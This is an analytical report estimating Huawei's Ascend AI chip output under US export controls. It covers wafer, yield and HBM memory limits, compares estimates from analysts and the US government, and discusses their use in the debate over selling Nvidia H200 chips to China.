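# Can Huawei build its 2026–2028 Ascend AI chips under US export controls? The outside assessments

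## What Huawei announced in September 2025, and what making the chips requires

On 18 September 2025 Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, published a three-year schedule for its Ascend chips. These are AI accelerators, processors used to train and run large AI models, and they are the main Chinese alternative to chips from the American company Nvidia. US export controls bar Huawei from the factories and memory makers that supply Nvidia, so the schedule left open how many Ascend chips Huawei could make. Forecasts of China's computing power depend on that number, as does much of the argument in Washington about what Nvidia may sell to Chinese customers. Research groups, chip analysts and the US Commerce Department have tried to estimate it, mostly with variants of one short calculation.

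### The roadmap

Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, presented the schedule at the company's annual conference in Shanghai. In his speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), he promised roughly one new generation a year, with double the computing speed each time. The text of the speech omits some memory figures, so those below for the 950PR, 960 and 970 come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

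| Chip | Planned date | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

One PFLOPS is a million billion arithmetic operations a second. The FP8 format stores each number in eight bits and FP4 in four. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Memory size determines how much of a model a chip can hold, and bandwidth determines how quickly the chip can read that data. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, the 950's FP8 speed is about half that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

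The two 950 chips have the same logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, but different memory. Huawei intends the PR for recommendation systems and for "prefill", the stage of inference (running a finished model) in which the model reads the user's prompt. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory, so slow memory slows it down relatively little. The DT is for training and for "decode", the stage in which the model writes its answer and has to read its weights repeatedly.

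Xu said Huawei was still working out the 970's specifications. The 288 GB of memory listed for that chip is no more than the 960 has, although Xu promised larger memory with every generation. The 960's date has since changed. By September 2026 Huawei was planning two versions, for the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

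### What Huawei left out

Xu said the Chinese mainland would lag in chip manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time", and Huawei's answer was to connect more chips together. Xu gave no production volumes for the new chips and did not name the foundry, the contract factory that would make their logic dies.

Even less is known about the memory. Xu described two "proprietary" kinds of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, but didn't name a manufacturer for either. Even if Huawei designed the memory itself, someone with a DRAM factory has to manufacture it. More than a year later, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, still found no named source for it.

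In the speech, Xu came closest to giving a production volume when he described the size of Huawei's systems. Huawei links its chips into what it calls SuperPoDs, groups of cabinets that work as a single computer. A full Atlas 950 SuperPoD holds 8,192 of the 950DT, and a full Atlas 960 SuperPoD holds 15,488 of the 960. Customers can join SuperPoDs into a SuperCluster. The 950 SuperCluster combines 64 SuperPoDs, for a total of 524,288 chips, and the 960 SuperCluster has more than one million chips, or about 65 SuperPoDs. Xu said the 950 SuperCluster would go on sale in the fourth quarter of 2026 and the 960 SuperCluster in the fourth quarter of 2027.

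These are the largest configurations on offer, so they show what a single large order would involve, but Huawei could keep to its schedule by selling a handful of much smaller systems. Xu said that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its previous SuperPoDs, each with up to 384 of the older Ascend 910C chips. If all were full, they would hold about 115,000 chips, and one Atlas 950 SuperCluster would need more than four times as many. According to Epoch AI, each 950 uses two logic dies and each 950DT uses four stacks of HBM. A single cluster would therefore need just over a million working logic dies and about 2.1 million HBM stacks, before any losses in assembly.

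### From wafer to finished chip

The logic die is made on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto it one layer at a time, and between exposures other machines deposit material or etch it away. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical dies, which the manufacturer tests and cuts apart. A lithography machine cannot print a die much larger than 850 mm², so a designer who wants more silicon in one chip has to put several dies side by side.

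A DRAM maker produces the memory dies in a different factory, thins them, and joins eight or twelve of them into one HBM stack with vertical connections running through the silicon. In the last step, packaging, an assembler mounts the logic dies and the HBM stacks close together on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with very dense wiring. The short distance allows thousands of parallel connections, which give HBM its speed. A fault during packaging can ruin several good components at once.

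### Which controls bind which step

US controls restricted Huawei's access to foundries first. The US government placed Huawei on its Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before selling controlled American technology to listed firms. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended its controls to any firm worldwide that uses US technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). All leading foundries use such equipment, so the rule closed off TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, at least as a lawful supplier. Huawei's main remaining option is SMIC, China's leading foundry. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei outsources its high-volume production to SMIC.

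SMIC in turn faces controls on equipment. It cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which can print very fine features in one exposure. SMIC instead uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times with offset patterns. This works, but it takes more machine time per wafer, and each extra exposure can introduce errors. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands also restrict some DUV machines, though unevenly. Patel and colleagues point out that one older ASML model, the NXT:1980, can make 7nm-class chips, the most advanced that SMIC produces, and that ASML could still ship it to China, even to some SMIC plants. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The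 bill was still a proposal in early December 2026. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had just called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

The memory controls are more recent. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced restrictions on HBM more advanced than HBM2E, an older generation. Patel and colleagues write that full compliance was not due until 31 December and that Chinese buyers stockpiled in the meantime. BIS also restricted equipment for advanced packaging and extended its controls to firms in South Korea, home to Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the three big HBM makers. The controls left a large gap, however, because CXMT, China's biggest DRAM maker and its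 main hope for domestic HBM, was not on the Entity List in September 2025 and could still buy American chip-making equipment, as the Congressional Research Service noted.

Packaging looks like the least constrained step. Chinese assembly firms such as JCET and Tongfu have done this kind of work for foreign customers for decades, and according to Epoch AI, the export controls do not cover several bonding, alignment and cutting tools used to stack dies.

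### The two limits

An outsider cannot count finished Ascend chips but can estimate the supply of parts. The usual method is to work out how many chips the logic dies would allow, then how many the memory would allow:

**Logic limit** = wafers × share given to Ascend × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

**Memory limit** = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield

**Output** = the smaller of the two

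Die yield is the share of manufactured dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of assembled chips that work. "HBM stacks" means the stacks Huawei can get after other Chinese chip designers have taken theirs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a foundry processes 10,000 wafers a month and gives half of them to Ascend. Each wafer holds 150 dies, 40% of the dies work, each chip needs two, and 90% of packages succeed. The foundry then makes 300,000 good dies a month, enough for 135,000 finished chips. But if Huawei gets 400,000 HBM stacks a month and each chip uses four, the memory limits output to 90,000 chips at the same packaging yield. Doubling the number of logic wafers would not raise output, because 100,000 good dies already go unused each month for lack of memory.

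Those unused dies can be stored, and so can HBM stacks. Stockpiles of either part can keep output above what current production would support until the stockpiles run out. Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished Ascend chip, so a memory line that opens late in the year adds almost nothing to that year's chip total.

Some of the inputs are much more reliable than others. Anyone who opens up a chip can count its dies and memory stacks, but outsiders have to infer wafer capacity, Ascend's share of it and the die yield, which only SMIC and Huawei know. These three are multiplied together, so errors in them compound. An analyst who overestimates each by 50% will get a logic limit more than three times the true figure.

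Xu called the 950PR's memory a low-cost HBM, but Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM in the usual sense. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies for HBM, and its modest bandwidth is closer to that of LPDDR, a cheaper memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. If that is right, the HBM shortage does not limit production of the 950PR, and an estimate of Huawei's chip output based only on HBM supply will leave it out.

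### Yield and die size

The simplest model of die yield is

Y = exp(−D·A)

where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the area of the die. It assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that one is enough to kill a die. A die of area A then catches D·A defects on average, and the formula gives the probability that it catches none. Doubling the area squares the yield: a process that gets 60% of its 300 mm² dies right will get 36% at 600 mm². The manufacturer of a large die loses twice over, since fewer of them fit on the wafer to begin with.

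Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor. If 70% of those dies work, the same defect density implies that only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The 70% is an assumption, and SMIC's actual yields are disputed.

Smaller dies have better yields, which may be why Huawei changed its design. Epoch AI estimates that the two logic dies of the 910C are about 665 mm² each and those of the 950 about 400 mm². At the defect density in the example, about 18% of the larger dies would work, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. Ignoring losses at the edge, a 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 106 of the larger dies or 176 of the smaller ones, so it would produce about 19 working dies at the larger size or 62 at the smaller. Part of that gain comes from cutting the wafer into smaller pieces, but the total area of working silicon still roughly doubles.

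Large dies can yield better than the formula predicts because defects tend to cluster, spoiling fewer dies, and because designers can include spare circuits so that a die with one faulty block can still be sold. For a chip with two dies, the manufacturer tests the dies before packaging and can pair any two that pass, even if they were not adjacent on the wafer. The logic limit therefore divides by the number of dies per chip instead of squaring the yield.

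Huawei's later chips will each need more wafer capacity and more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960's dies on the same process as the 950's, and the 970's on one that fits only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the promised doubling in speed would then have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and either way SMIC would get fewer chips from each wafer. The 960 also has twice the memory of the 950DT, so the same amount of HBM will equip half as many chips.

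## Estimates made in 2025: enough logic dies, too little memory

When Xu announced the roadmap, estimates of Huawei's 2025 output had been circulating for months. They covered the Ascend chips Huawei was then selling. The 910B has one logic die, and the 910C has two of the same dies in one package. In June the Commerce Department put the year's total at no more than 200,000 chips. In September SemiAnalysis put it at 805,000. A third estimate, published in March by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, helps explain the gap.

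### SMIC's wafers and yield

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reported that SMIC was processing about 20,000 wafers a month on its 7nm-class process, all at its SN2 plant in Shanghai, and expected to reach 50,000 by the end of 2025. Gregory Allen, who wrote the paper and directs the think tank's AI centre, relied heavily on unnamed people in industry and government.

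The sources attributed the jump to a transfer of equipment. SMIC already had plenty of lithography machines but lacked American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. Two other Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such tools after telling the American suppliers that they would use them only for chips less advanced than 14nm. Huawei's plant in Dongguan also had some. The sources said this equipment moved to SN2 in early 2025, which left floor space as the next limit. SMIC's earlier public statements implied that SN2 had room for about 42,500 wafers a month. CSIS could not tell whether SMIC planned to fit more production into SN2 or to use a neighbouring plant as well.

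Each wafer has room for about 80 of the 910B's dies, allowing for losses at the edge. One source told CSIS that about 20% of the dies, or 16 per wafer, were fully functional. The Financial Times, citing two anonymous people, had just reported a yield of about 40%, but CSIS's industry sources said that figure was wrong.

Both figures could describe the same wafers. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work at reduced performance, for which Huawei has few customers. Whether a die counts as fully functional may also depend on how many working cores Huawei requires. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Huawei's 910B models have only 20 to 25 active computing cores, compared with 30 to 32 in the original 910, which TSMC made. One of its two explanations is that SMIC's yields were too low for Huawei to activate more.

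The lower figure fits better with CSIS's report that SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone processors is 50–70%. Under the simple yield formula, a 70% phone yield corresponds to about 18% on a die of the 910B's size, while a 40% yield on that larger die would require a phone yield of about 83%. This check is coarse, because a 50% phone yield would imply only 3% on the larger die. But a 40% yield would also have put SMIC about level with TSMC in 2020, when 41.5% of Nvidia's 7nm dies were free of defects. That seems high for a foundry short of inspection tools. Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, estimated about 30% in May, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

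With CSIS's inputs, the logic limit at the end of 2025 works out as follows:

50,000 wafers × 80 dies × 20% = **800,000 good dies a month**

800,000 ÷ 2 dies per chip = **400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month**

400,000 × 75% packaging yield = **300,000 finished 910Cs a month**

CSIS estimates 400,000 chips a month but notes that packaging losses would lower that. Its industry sources put packaging yield at 75%, which would leave 300,000 chips a month, or 3.6 million a year. At the 20,000 wafers a month that SMIC was processing in early 2025, the same calculation gives 120,000 chips a month. The Financial Times's yield figure would double both estimates.

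These figures are upper limits, because they assume that SMIC uses its best process only for Ascend dies and that Huawei has enough memory for all of them. CSIS thought the first assumption unlikely, since Huawei also needs 7nm-class wafers for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment, and SMIC has other customers. It also said it was unclear how much HBM Huawei had. CSIS calculated the number of dies per wafer itself, but its figures for current and planned wafer capacity, die yield and packaging yield come from unnamed sources.

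### The Commerce Department's 200,000

In early June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips. TrendForce (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, took that to include smartphone chips as well as AI chips. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* describes a House hearing on 12 June, where Representative Bill Huizenga asked whether the number was the government's formal projection and whether it covered Huawei's chips or all Chinese AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, replied that it was the government's assessment of Huawei alone. He said the company could make "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips in 2025 and that most or all of them would go to companies in China.

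Another member of the committee called that a surprisingly small number. Kessler had warned that it was critical "not to have a false sense of security" about it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). His reason was that China was investing huge sums in both the quantity and the quality of its chips.

Commerce does not appear to have published a wafer count, a yield or other working for the 200,000, but CSIS's inputs can reproduce it. To finish 200,000 910Cs at a 75% packaging yield, Huawei needs about 533,000 good dies. At 16 good dies per wafer, that takes about 33,000 wafers over the year, or 2,800 a month, which is 14% of the 20,000 a month that SMIC was processing in early 2025. Commerce could therefore have accepted everything CSIS reported about SMIC's process and still reached its low total by assuming that SMIC used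 most of its wafers for other chips, but it is not known whether it reasoned that way.

### SemiAnalysis and the memory limit

On 8 September, ten days before Huawei's announcement, Patel and colleagues published a much higher estimate at SemiAnalysis. They estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. They put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called those figures conservative. Their 2025 capacity figure is close to the 50,000 in CSIS's report.

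With that much capacity, they argued, logic dies would soon stop being the problem, and SMIC could produce more than a million Ascend dies with as little as a single-digit percentage of its wafers. Their yields come from their own model, and they describe them as conservative without stating them in the text. But the claim is easy to test with CSIS's 80 dies per wafer, taking the million dies as a year's output:

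| Die yield | Good dies per wafer | Wafers a month for 1 million dies a year | Share of 45,000 | Share of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 5,200 | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 24 | 3,500 | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 32 | 2,600 | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 40 | 2,100 | 4.6% | 3.5% |

The claim holds at SMIC's capacity for the end of 2025 if the yield is above about 23%, but fails narrowly at 20%. At the capacity forecast for 2026, it holds even at 20%. The claim is therefore sound, but a million dies is only enough for 500,000 910Cs before packaging losses and 375,000 after them.

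Patel and colleagues also cannot be literally right that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month "to produce millions of Ascend die per month". That many wafers carry only 1.6 million dies, so even a perfect yield would not give millions a month. "Per year" would fit, because 20,000 wafers a month would give 3.8 million good dies a year at a 20% yield and 9.6 million at 50%. It would also fit their next estimate, that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it gave Ascend its whole advanced capacity.

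The article's bigger claim is about memory. Huawei built its 2025 chips with foreign HBM, most of it bought before the US controls took effect. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks that reached China, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Seven million arrived in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. The 910B uses four 16 GB stacks, by CSET's reading of Huawei's documents, and the 910C uses eight. Thirteen million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if none are wasted in packaging, or 1.2 million at CSIS's packaging yield.

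Some memory also reached China after the deadline. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) described a route through a gap in the rules, which covered bare HBM stacks but not finished chips below a certain computing speed. By their account, Samsung's distributor CoAsia supplied HBM to the chip-design company Faraday, which had a packaging firm mount it next to a cheap logic die using weak solder. Buyers in China could then remove the memory and discard the rest. By September, the SemiAnalysis analysts believed this trade had stopped after they exposed it.

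That left CXMT, which had plenty of DRAM capacity, about 250,000 wafers a month. In principle, China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of its wafers. But CXMT lacked the tools to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, and experience in getting good yields from stacking. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, which they said was enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 2 million is enough for exactly 250,000, and 300,000 would need 2.4 million. Neither figure allows for packaging losses.

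They concluded that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it found more foreign memory. With enough HBM to match SMIC's logic dies, they thought, it could have made more than 5 million 910Cs instead of 300,000. Making that many would take far more than a single-digit share of SMIC's wafers. Five million 910Cs contain 10 million good dies, and 60,000 wafers a month carry about 58 million dies a year, good and bad. Before any packaging losses, SMIC would have to give Ascend half of its advanced wafers at a yield of about 35%, or an equivalent combination. But even a much smaller supply of logic dies could exceed what CXMT's memory could support.

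### Why the two totals differ fourfold

Foreign parts probably explain most of the gap between 200,000 and 805,000. SemiAnalysis counted finished chips wherever their components came from, and many of the logic dies came from TSMC. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei got round the US ban by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. They estimate that this gave Huawei 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs across 2024 and 2025 if none were lost in packaging. Government officials had given CSIS a lower figure of more than 2 million.

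That stockpile was large compared with what Huawei shipped. SemiAnalysis's 2025 total of 805,000 chips contains about 1.46 million dies if all the chips other than the 910Cs were single-die 910Bs. The 507,000 chips of 2024 add at least another half a million dies. After packaging losses, the TSMC dies could still have supplied all or nearly all of both years' production, so Huawei could have shipped its 2025 chips even if SMIC made very few dies.

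Commerce seems to have counted only what China could make itself. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), wrote to Lutnick in August 2025 that the department projected Huawei would "indigenously manufacture" up to 200,000 Ascend chips. This reading is likely but not certain, because "indigenously" is Moolenaar's word and the reported versions of Kessler's answer refer only to "production capacity".

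It also leaves a real disagreement about SMIC's output. Patel and colleagues wrote that the reported 200,000 was "significantly off the mark". They expected SMIC's production for 2025 to reach 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many of which would sit unfinished for lack of memory. That is over seven times Commerce's figure, which appears to measure the same thing. It amounts to about 2.5 million good dies, which at a 20% yield would take 13,000 wafers a month, or well over half of what CSIS says SMIC was processing at the start of the year. They also say that Huawei would have made 1.175 million chips in 2025 with unlimited memory. That is hard to reconcile with SMIC alone making enough dies for 1.5 million chips, in addition to those from TSMC, unless packaging losses were heavy.

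The physical evidence leans towards a small role for SMIC, at least until mid-2025. In April, Patel and colleagues wrote that the US government, the Canadian chip-analysis firm TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that all of them contained TSMC dies. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C. It initially released the results only to subscribers, then published the main findings in October. It had opened several samples and found logic dies from TSMC and an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Notebookcheck reported TSMC's reply that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling it.

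A teardown shows where the parts in one chip came from, but a handful of samples is too few to establish the proportions across hundreds of thousands of chips. Huawei may also have used its TSMC dies first and kept SMIC's for later. Still, if SMIC had been supplying most of the dies in finished 910Cs by then, it would be a little surprising for the samples to contain none.

### The count for 2025

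Most later counts were close to SemiAnalysis's 805,000. The market research firm IDC put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000 chips, according to data that Reuters saw and The Decoder reported in *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei had produced 800,000. In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* described 800,000 as a "very aggressive" assumption, "double the highest public estimates", although SemiAnalysis had published a slightly higher number three months earlier.

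The estimates share evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Epoch AI starts its memory calculation from the same 13 million stacks as SemiAnalysis. Unlike the others, Epoch AI publishes its model and inputs, but it warns that its chip counts are estimates, "often with significant uncertainty". IDC's number is probably the most independent, though it counts shipments within China, which can differ from production in the same year.

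Some sources also gave lower estimates. In September 2025 people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that the company had about 300,000 910Cs for the year, 200,000 to sell and 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. They put the total supply at up to 1 million dies, including inventory, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The 910Cs would use 600,000 of those dies. If Huawei turned all the rest into 910Bs, it would have had at most 700,000 chips in total. That is not far below the other totals, but it includes fewer than half as many 910Cs as SemiAnalysis expected. The mix affects total computing power because a 910C contains twice as much logic as a 910B.

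The analysis firm DIGITIMES (2026) forecast that all Chinese vendors together would ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136% from 2025, which implies only about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million from Chinese vendors that year, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. DIGITIMES may be leaving out weaker chips that IDC includes. If Huawei had half of the smaller total, it shipped about 450,000. About 800,000 is the best-supported figure for Huawei in 2025. The estimate of 200,000 looks far too low as a count of finished chips, though it may still be a reasonable estimate of SMIC's contribution.

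SemiAnalysis was less accurate about the stockpile of foreign memory, which it expected to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and that 80% of packages succeed. On those assumptions, making 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI thinks smuggled HBM also went into the 2025 chips, which would have saved enough of the stockpile for 150,000 more. It calls its smuggling estimate "highly uncertain and speculative" because it infers the quantity from unusually high revenue at CoAsia and Faraday and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

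## How the estimates were used in the dispute over selling Nvidia chips to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 matches the H100 in processing power and has faster memory. Until then the best Nvidia chip that Chinese firms could legally buy was the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power. Fortune (2025) linked the approval to Trump's close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. But the reported justification concerned Huawei and included an estimate of how many Ascend chips the company could make.

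### The White House estimate

Trump concluded that selling Nvidia's H200 to China carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). The account relies on one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. Officials had compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs, with Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 newer Blackwell chips, and found that they performed equally well. They also expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in a 12 December letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). Earlier forecasts had been a few hundred thousand for 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*. Tom's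 Hardware noted that Bloomberg itself had recently reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

The comparison of systems is valid on some measures. A CloudMatrix reaches 300 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision and has 3.6 times the memory of an NVL72, according to TechRadar. It also uses nearly four times the power and more than five times as many chips. The comparison is little help in judging how much computing power Huawei can supply, because that depends on how many chips it produces. A million 910Cs would fill only about 2,600 CloudMatrix systems.

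Three million 910Cs would need 24 million HBM stacks, even with no packaging losses. Patel and colleagues counted only about 15 million in the foreign stockpile and CXMT's 2026 output combined, and Huawei had already used many of those. Logic dies were less of an obstacle. With unlimited memory, CSIS's inputs for SMIC at the end of 2025 give a ceiling of 3.6 million 910Cs a year, which fits "a few million" rather well. The officials may have used a limit based on logic dies alone, without accounting for memory, but nobody has published their calculation.

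### The case for selling

Advocates of selling can accept that Huawei is far behind Nvidia worldwide. Their argument works if Huawei can serve Chinese customers well enough, because a ban would then take sales from Nvidia without depriving China of much computing power. A ban would also help Huawei, since Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia would have to buy from Huawei, giving it money for its next chips and developers who write software for them. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) quotes Huang calling Huawei "the single most formidable technology company in China" and puts its chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025 and about $12 billion in 2026. Rhodium Group's research note *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) summarizes Huang's side as arguing that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance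 to keep it dependent on American computing power.

The White House made a similar argument. Its spokesman Kush Desai told Bloomberg that the administration was committed to "ensuring the dominance of the American tech stack" without compromising national security. Officials had considered everything from exporting no AI chips to exporting all of them to flood the market and overwhelm Huawei. They compromised by allowing the H200 while still barring Blackwell.

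Some of the best evidence for this view comes from CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell. They point out that Beijing had pressed Chinese firms for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were better. The controls gave those firms their own reason to switch, since any foreign supplier might be cut off next. The paper cites a TrendForce projection that domestic suppliers would take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. That share is hard to interpret because it would rise if Nvidia's sales fell, even if Chinese production did not grow.

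### The CFR reply

Within days Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, responded to the White House's reasoning in a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). He had also disputed Huang's claim that China was "nanoseconds behind", according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. His first argument in the CFR paper used Huawei's own roadmap. He calculated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. The 950, due in 2026, had a lower rating than the 910C, which Huawei was already selling. No Huawei chip would beat the H200 until the 960, which Huawei then planned for late 2027 and has since brought forward.

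McGuire's ratings use total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Published speeds give roughly these results:

| Chip | Speed | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.78 PFLOPS at 16 bits | 12,500 |
| Ascend 950 | 1 PFLOPS at 8 bits | 8,000 |
| Ascend 960 | 2 PFLOPS at 8 bits | 16,000 |
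| Nvidia H200 | 2 PFLOPS at 8 bits | 16,000 |

The 950 rates about a third lower than the 910C, but the 910C has no native support for FP8, as McGuire mentions in an appendix. A model that uses FP8 would have to run in another format on the 910C. If that format were 16-bit, the 950 would run the model over a quarter faster. How much of a step backwards the 950 is therefore depends on the workload. McGuire thought the lower rating might mean that SMIC had made few or none of the earlier chips. The TSMC dies found in teardowns and the 950's smaller dies are consistent with this.

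The second argument was a forecast of total computing power, with a median and a high case for Huawei:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 0.4 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 0.8 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

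All the Huawei chips are 910Cs in 2025, half are 910Cs and half 950s in 2026, and all are 950s in 2027. In the high case, Huawei's chip count rises from 18% of Nvidia's to 40%, but its share of computing power falls by more than half. The decline is due entirely to Nvidia's faster chips and the 950's lower rating. At those ratings, Huawei would need around 100 million chips in 2027 to reach half of Nvidia's computing power, so a moderate error in the production estimate would hardly change the comparison.

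McGuire's paper mistakenly leaves out SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000 chips for 2025. It attributes to the firm an estimate of only 200,000–300,000 finished chips that year, which is close to the range SemiAnalysis's September report gave for 2026. So the case McGuire presented as aggressive was close to the best available estimate for 2025, and his median was about half that estimate. The error also worked partly against him, because SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 to far below even his median.

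The conclusion about Nvidia holds even in the high case. Somala and Bye (2026) also support it in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a later paper that puts Huawei's 2026 computing power at about 4% of Nvidia's. But that comparison doesn't settle whether to sell chips to China, because the advocates of selling were arguing about supply inside China. A company with 4% of Nvidia's output could still meet a good part of Chinese demand.

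McGuire's calculation about the H200 is more relevant. He warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four big Chinese companies split them equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, which he described as the largest then operating. The warning follows from his figures, because three million H200s equal six million Ascend 950s by the ratings above, and his high case has Huawei making only four million in 2027.

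It can also be run with the other side's numbers. The table shows how much three million H200s would add to Huawei's output in 2026 under each estimate, taking "a few million" as three million:

| Estimate of Huawei's 2026 output | Equivalent in H200s | Supply with the H200s added |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 910Cs (reported plan) | 0.5 million | 7 times as large |
| 2 million mixed chips (CFR high case) | 1.3 million | 3.3 times as large |
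| 3 million 910Cs (White House) | 2.3 million | 2.3 times as large |

Even by the officials' own estimate, exports on that scale would have more than doubled the supply. McGuire counted only Huawei's chips on the Chinese side, which weakens his argument. IDC counted about as many chips from other Chinese vendors as from Huawei in 2025. If those chips were half as powerful as Huawei's on average and kept pace with them, China's output in his high case would match three million H200s in 2027, a year or two earlier than he said. In his median case, it would still fall well short.

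### Tying exports to what China can make

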